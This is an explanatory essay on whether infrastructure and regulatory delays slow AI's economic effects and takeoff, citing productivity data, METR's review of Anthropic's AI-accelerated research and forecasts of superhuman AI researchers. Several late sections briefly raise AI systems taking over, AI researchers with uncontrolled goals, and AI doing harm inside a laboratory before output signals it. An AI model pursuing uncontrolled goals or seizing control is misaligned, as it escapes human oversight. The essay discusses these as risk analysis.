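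Other economists and AI researchers expect much faster growth. In their models, AI can eventually do all the work, so an economy can add to its workforce by building more machines. If machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year and their owners reinvest half of it, the stock of machines and its output both grow by 25 per cent a year, ignoring wear and tear. Growth speeds up if the machines also do research. The research group Epoch AI released a model of this kind, called GATE, in 2025. In GATE, spending on computing power increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

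Economists and AI optimists agree on much of the mathematics. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces their disagreement largely to how seriously each takes bottlenecks in production. For example, the fastest growth that Jones and Tonetti consider for 2040 is 13 per cent a year, but Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30 per cent, expecting automation to come sooner than they allow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances quickly enough.

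The medical cases show how long people can keep doing a task after software is able to do it. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch as soon as a machine is cheap enough, without waiting for scanners, data links or committee approval. Their historical figures include these delays because they are based on what firms did, but their faster scenario assumes that hospitals and builders can automate as quickly as computer makers.

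### Are the largest sectors closed to AI?

In his 2023 essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado argued that AI would do little for economic growth because rules hold back the largest sectors. Land-use law limits housing, and permitting slows the construction of power plants and transport links. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of dysfunction in the industry. Dourado expected AI to transform media, but media are only about 2 per cent of world output. He gave the example of online video, which succeeded but added little to economic growth.

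Dourado's argument is a version of the weak-link model in which law and politics create the weak links. These obstacles are mostly institutional conditions rather than infrastructure, so neither better models nor more equipment would remove them. If he is right, the sectors he names would also take a growing share of spending as everything else became cheaper.

Dourado's examples have held up unevenly. Even California has allowed driverless taxis to operate, and in April 2026 it agreed to let companies test and deploy heavy driverless vehicles too. But taxis are a small part of transport, and clinical trials are still slow. Finance is also a problem for his argument, since its productivity has grown quickly despite heavy regulation. He also wrote that the productivity revival of 1995–2005 was arguably due to the opening of China's economy, whereas Oliner and his colleagues found that computers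 were a main cause of its first half.

Rules can also change when keeping them does enough harm. If AI could find good drug candidates cheaply, slow trials would hurt patients and companies more than they do now, and both would have more reason to press for reform. Regulation would then delay AI's economic effect for an uncertain time rather than limit it permanently. Such delays can be long. American hospitals still cannot use a national patient number, nearly thirty years after Congress blocked funding for one.

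### Which industries use AI

The Census Bureau surveys American businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 per cent of firms used it in some part of their business between November 2025 and January 2026. The share of workers employed by these firms was higher, at 32 per cent, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used it.

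The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks industries nationally by AI use. Information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin, while farming, transport and construction lag. Two of the three lagging industries have few digital records of their physical work, but they also have fewer office tasks that a chatbot could do, so the ranking can't show whether they lag because of missing infrastructure or a lack of suitable uses.

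AI use among firms has grown slowly lately. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17 and 20 per cent from December to early May, although 22 per cent had expected over the winter to be using it within six months. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because in November 2025 the Bureau changed its question from whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services to whether it used AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

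### Manufacturers and banks that adopted AI

Studies of firms that already use AI can show whether the dip in the productivity J-curve is real. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran and colleagues working with the Census Bureau, is the best of them. It uses data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Manufacturers that adopted AI, for example to inspect parts or schedule machines, became less productive and less profitable at first. They also bought more robots, cut staff and built up stocks of half-finished goods, as one would expect while a factory reorganises.

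Older businesses lost the most after adopting AI. About a third of their losses came from dropping established ways of managing production, such as tracking targets. Manufacturers that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later on, so the initial dip was followed by gains. But this comparison includes only survivors, and some of the others may have failed because their investment never paid off. The data also predate generative AI, which needs less equipment, so an office that adopts a chatbot may see a shorter dip or none.

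The evidence for banks is much weaker. In *The Innovation Tax*, Kikuchi (2026) compared 41 American banks that had adopted AI with 85 that had not, and estimated that adoption cut return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) by 4.28 percentage points. The estimated fall was 5.17 points for smaller banks and 1.29 for larger ones. Kikuchi attributes it to the cost of installing AI and expects gains to follow.

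The result is too large to believe. The average return on equity in his data was 10.8 per cent, so AI would have cut a typical bank's profit by about 40 per cent. He also counted a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mentioned any of a list of terms, including "digital transformation" and "robo-advisor", which a bank can use without installing anything. Adoption in his data began in early 2023, when rising interest rates were hurting some banks far more than others. Using another method in the same paper, he found that adopters were slightly more profitable. The study therefore does little to show whether banks are on a J-curve.

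### American productivity in 2026

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). The rate in manufacturing was only 0.3 per cent. Quarterly rates vary a lot, so the change over a full year is a better guide. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), for example, gives a preliminary 1.4 per cent for the second quarter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1 per cent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, well above the 1.3 per cent rate of 2005–15 but below the 2.8 per cent rate of 1995–2004.

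Most of the improvement in labour productivity growth so far comes from investment. Sytsma found that the contribution of extra capital per worker rose from 0.3 percentage points a year in 2010–19 to 0.9 since 2023. A more skilled workforce added another 0.2 points, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. Data centres count as capital from the day they open, so building many of them can raise output per hour before their customers have changed how they work.

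Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that an industry with an AI adoption rate 10 percentage points higher had productivity growth about 2 percentage points higher between late 2023 and mid-2025. But adoption explained only about a fifth of the variation in growth between industries, and productive industries may adopt AI sooner. Adoption explained almost none of the variation in how much each industry added to the national pickup in productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than that of the information industry, which uses far more AI.

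In an Indeed Hiring Lab survey of economists, 70 per cent expected AI to give productivity a modest-to-moderate boost over the next three years, and 4 per cent expected a transformative one. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab at Yale, told Quartz that the data were "really, really noisy" and warned against overestimating how far firms had got with AI.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has moved into a period of fast growth. At the end of 2025, the chance was 57 per cent based on output per hour, but only 21 per cent based on total factor productivity. The model showed a similar gap when it used only data up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The similarity is encouraging, but this is a single precedent, and economists chose it knowing that a boom followed.

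### Signs that the delay is ending

The clearest sign that organisations are beginning to benefit from AI, rather than just buying it, would be total factor productivity growth catching up with growth in output per hour. The gains should also spread. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by how much they had added to productivity growth since 2022 and found that the lowest-ranked ones, which make up 64 per cent of the economy, had together added nothing. That share should fall as AI reaches more industries.

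Figures on how much work AI does, such as the share of visit notes it drafts or pathology cases it reads, would be more useful than the share of firms that use it. In health care, Haver Analytics suggests watching the sector's share of jobs and its official productivity figures. Hospitals treating more patients with the same staff would be a better sign of a gain than more hospitals buying AI. Official statistics could still miss part of the gain because they measure the quality of care poorly.

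Firms newly adopting AI should begin to recover sooner than the early manufacturers did, as suppliers and consultants learn what works. If generative AI takes about as long to produce gains as business computers did, a company that reorganised its work around it in 2024 should show them by about 2031.

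## What infrastructure delays mean for takeoff speed

Takeoff speed usually means how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some economists and AI researchers also use the term for how fast economic growth accelerates as a result. People on both sides of the takeoff debate cite hospitals and factories as evidence, although these mainly show how fast particular sectors change.

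### Ability, output and regulated sectors

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines takeoff by ability. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) instead defines a slow takeoff by output, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows by about 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would require growth about six times as fast as today's.

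| What speeds up | What to measure | How much hospitals tell us |
|---|---|---|
| AI ability inside laboratories | Time from human-level AI to far better AI | Little |
| Total output | Growth of GDP or world output | Something, since slow sectors can hold back the total |
| Regulated sectors | Share of the work that AI does | A great deal |

In the weak-link models, a large sector that improves slowly, such as hospitals, limits output gains across the economy. But an AI lab can train its next model even if no pathologist has bought a scanner.

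### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that invention, innovation (building products) and diffusion are each limited by different factors.

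Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because nobody can foresee every way a complex model might fail. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs still rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They cite Epic's first sepsis model as an example of what can go wrong with a more complex one.

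Product development is slow when a product can only improve through use in the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took two decades because each round had to be safe before the next could be bigger. Much of what companies know is unwritten, and privacy rules limit what they can share, so developers may have to repeat this process in every sector, and sometimes in every organisation.

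Even where mistakes do little harm, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The American doctors who had note-drafting software likewise used it in a minority of visits.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if researchers could speed up progress in AI methods without limit, because they think both the benefits and the risks of AI come mainly from deployment. They also doubt that AI will suddenly start improving itself. Developers already rely heavily on AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect its role to grow gradually.

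### The critics and a later clarification

The forum reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions absorb technology slowly and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Its main objection is that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions, not about the technology. For example, most American hospitals still send some records by post or fax, but this is not evidence that the internet is a minor invention.

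The reply also argues that AI is more like social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread in years, than like personal computers. This comparison suits a chatbot, which people can start using without asking anyone, but not diagnostic AI in a laboratory that still works from glass slides.

Narayanan and Kapoor narrowed their claim in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. They explained that slow diffusion supports only their argument about the labour market. An attacker does not need to wait for an organisation to adopt AI, and their view of misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI and on how well society prepares.

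The essay leaves open what happens if AI companies are the fastest adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor treat research and deployment as separate, but a company that uses its own model to build the next one is doing both.

### The laboratory as its own customer

AI research needs code, computing power and staff, and it involves few regulated users. The people who build a model can start using it the day it works, without persuading an insurer or replacing an old building. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code as of May 2026. It also describes a remaining gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. The gap resembles the one between junior staff, who carry out tasks that others specify, and the most senior, who decide which problems are worth working on.

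Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson gave about even odds that this would take less than three years. A task counted as soon as AI could readily do it, even if organisations were still using people for it, so delays in hospitals hardly affect his estimate.

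Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) asks whether better software alone could keep speeding up research. The key quantity, *r*, is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort to date doubles. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the laboratory do twice as much research on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−*r*)/*r*) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

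| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.7 years |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Eth and Davidson think *r* could well be above 1, but researchers have little data for estimating it. This simple version also assumes that more thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips. If researchers have to test most ideas in large experiments, the AI will spend much of its time waiting for computing power.

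### What METR found at Anthropic

In 2026 outsiders got a first detailed look at this feedback inside a leading company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October examining Anthropic's internal performance data, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

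METR's estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent.

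In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. If each normally provides half of it, and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the number of experiments stays on its old path, labour has to rise ninefold, the square of the threefold speed-up in algorithms.

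Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times at the start and thinks today's figure may be about ten, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. But people are poor judges of their own speed, and Cotra's figure would be much lower if the true acceleration were nearer METR's lower estimates.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress was slower than the scenario had predicted, at about 65 per cent of its pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent.

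METR's study changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they took its figures to mean that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI, five months ahead of the scenario. They forecast when a company will have a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that the company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

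| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on which research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growing benefit from each gain in ability | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model of Davidson's, if software can keep improving itself | Some time in 2027 |
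| The group's full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from one company over about a year. In August, even the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. This surprise may mean that the model was wrong, but the new measurement could also be too high.

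The forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and it also covers many sceptics.

### Google's conflicting accounts

Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of Google's AI research and development, although AI was automating some components. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

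A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, for AI that helps scientists to design, train and debug its successors. Under that definition both accounts can be true, because AI may do a lot of useful work while the whole process, including waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next, takes about as long as before. AI could also be keeping the pace steady, if progress would otherwise have slowed as ideas became harder to find.

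Google and Anthropic may differ in how well they use AI, or METR may have overestimated the change at Anthropic. The evidence that AI helps AI research is good, but the evidence of how much it helps will remain much weaker until more companies give outsiders access.

### Could slow sectors slow the laboratories?

AI laboratories need revenue to buy chips, and they get none from hospitals that don't adopt AI. But their revenue has grown quickly without those hospitals. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier and up about 47 per cent from the previous quarter.

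Suppose slow adoption in regulated sectors cost Anthropic a third of its sales. If the remaining sales still grew by 47 per cent a quarter, the company would reach any given revenue only about three months late. If growth fell to 10 per cent a quarter, the delay would be about a year. Slow adoption there therefore causes a longer delay once demand in the faster sectors is mostly met and growth slows.

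Spending is already far ahead of sales. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter and about $895 billion in future commitments, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. By Fortune's figures, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025. They can pay for much of this from advertising, shopping and cloud services.

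Investors are paying for what they expect AI to do later. According to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*, Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the build-out as a bet on recursive self-improvement and admitted that today's revenue cannot justify it. He also warned of a possible "air pocket". Sales to hospitals and banks therefore have only a weak effect on AI investment now, but they would matter a great deal if investors lost patience before the bet paid off.

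**Power and chips.** Electricity is a regulated sector, and delays there could hold AI laboratories back directly. Epoch AI puts the largest operating AI data centre at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Its operators need grid connections and permits as well as money. Epoch also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. Anthropic mainly blamed its loss on expensive short-term computing contracts, which suggests it could not get enough capacity on better terms. Even so, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

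Learning how patients respond to a treatment requires data from real patients. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the need for such data to limit AI in medicine and economic policy, where experiments on people have to be slow. But AI research produces most of the data it needs, since a computer can run an experiment and score the result. Much of METR's evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, and progress may be slower on other tasks. Abilities could therefore become very uneven, with AI much better than people at programming but not yet trustworthy on a hospital ward.

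Shortages of power and chips look like the infrastructure delays most likely to slow AI laboratories in the next few years. Missing scanners or data links in hospitals would have little effect on those laboratories.

### Ways round the delay

AI companies can sell to sectors that already have the infrastructure they need, such as software and professional services. This could raise output for a while, although in the weak-link models each further gain in those sectors adds less to the total. Some suppliers can also bring their own infrastructure, as Waymo did, but few medical services are as easy to separate from the organisations around them.

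New firms have no old system to write off, the same advantage newcomers had with electric motors. AI that can write most of a company's software also lowers the cost of starting one. But a new bank still needs a licence and a new hospital still needs staff and buildings, so regulated sectors would probably see fewer new firms than software or advertising.

Governments can remove institutional barriers quickly when they have a strong reason. When the pandemic began in 2020, the United States relaxed Medicare's restrictions on remote appointments. Phone and video visits rose from 0.1 per cent of Medicare primary care visits in February to 43.5 per cent in April, according to the Department of Health and Human Services. The rule change was not the only cause, since doctors and patients already had phones and many patients were afraid to visit a clinic. A waiver would have done much less for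 digital pathology, which requires laboratories to have slide scanners.

A country that feared falling behind a rival might waive rules on a larger scale. Governments can also impose restrictions quickly, as China did when it paused robotaxi authorisations after the Wuhan breakdown.

### Why output is a poor alarm

Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, argued in *Against GDP as a Metric for Timelines and Takeoff Speeds* (2020) that people should not wait for faster economic growth as a sign that AI is becoming dangerous. He was concerned with the last moment at which people can still prevent a catastrophe, which could come before growth speeds up. An AI system might do harm from inside a laboratory, or a small group might use it to gain a decisive advantage, before it had generated much revenue.

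Infrastructure delays could make a takeoff look more sudden to someone who watches only the economy, because they slow the spread of AI. Christiano argued in a 2018 essay that before anyone has AI that can transform the world, someone will have slightly worse AI that is already very valuable, so the economy should show signs first. But if the slightly worse AI takes ten years to spread through hospitals and banks and its successor arrives after one, little of the earlier AI's value will appear in output in time to serve as a warning.

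Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while American output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent. Annualised, that quarter's revenue equals only about 0.2 per cent of American GDP. It also takes about a year of official productivity data to distinguish a change from noise, and the whole transition to superintelligence takes the same amount of time in Davidson's toy model.

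AI companies' revenue may be a better signal than national output. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead use revenue as one way to predict when AI will automate coding. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. That measure is closer to the danger Kokotajlo had in mind, but it relies heavily on reports from the companies and their staff.

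Anthropic has written an alarm of this kind into its safety policy. According to Cotra, the company considers progress "dramatically accelerated" when it is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing that it might reach this point imminently, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. An alarm like this can go off long before output changes, but outsiders need access to the company's data to know whether it has gone off.

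### Which risks slow adoption delays

When a sector adopts AI slowly, people have more time to adapt to the risks of using it there. If English hospital trusts install chest software one at a time, doctors at the early ones can report its mistakes before the rest depend on it. That time may still be short, because a vendor can switch on a built-in tool at many hospitals at once, as Epic did with its first sepsis model.

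Other risks don't depend on regulated sectors adopting AI. Lifland and colleagues worry that companies will use AI researchers whose goals they have failed to control, and that China could steal the method for training them. Either could happen before any hospital had bought the model. They want companies to pause or slow the most advanced development, and an international agreement to follow.

Slow adoption can increase the danger from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor list hospitals, schools and power grids among the systems with weak defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks. A hospital that takes two years to approve a new tool may take as long to approve a defensive one, while an attacker can use a new model the day it is released. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend spending on defences now rather than relying on restrictions on who can use AI, since freely available models are only months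 behind the best ones.

Biological attacks are somewhat different, because an attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and learn laboratory skills that are hard to pick up from text. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest adding obstacles at these steps, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders.
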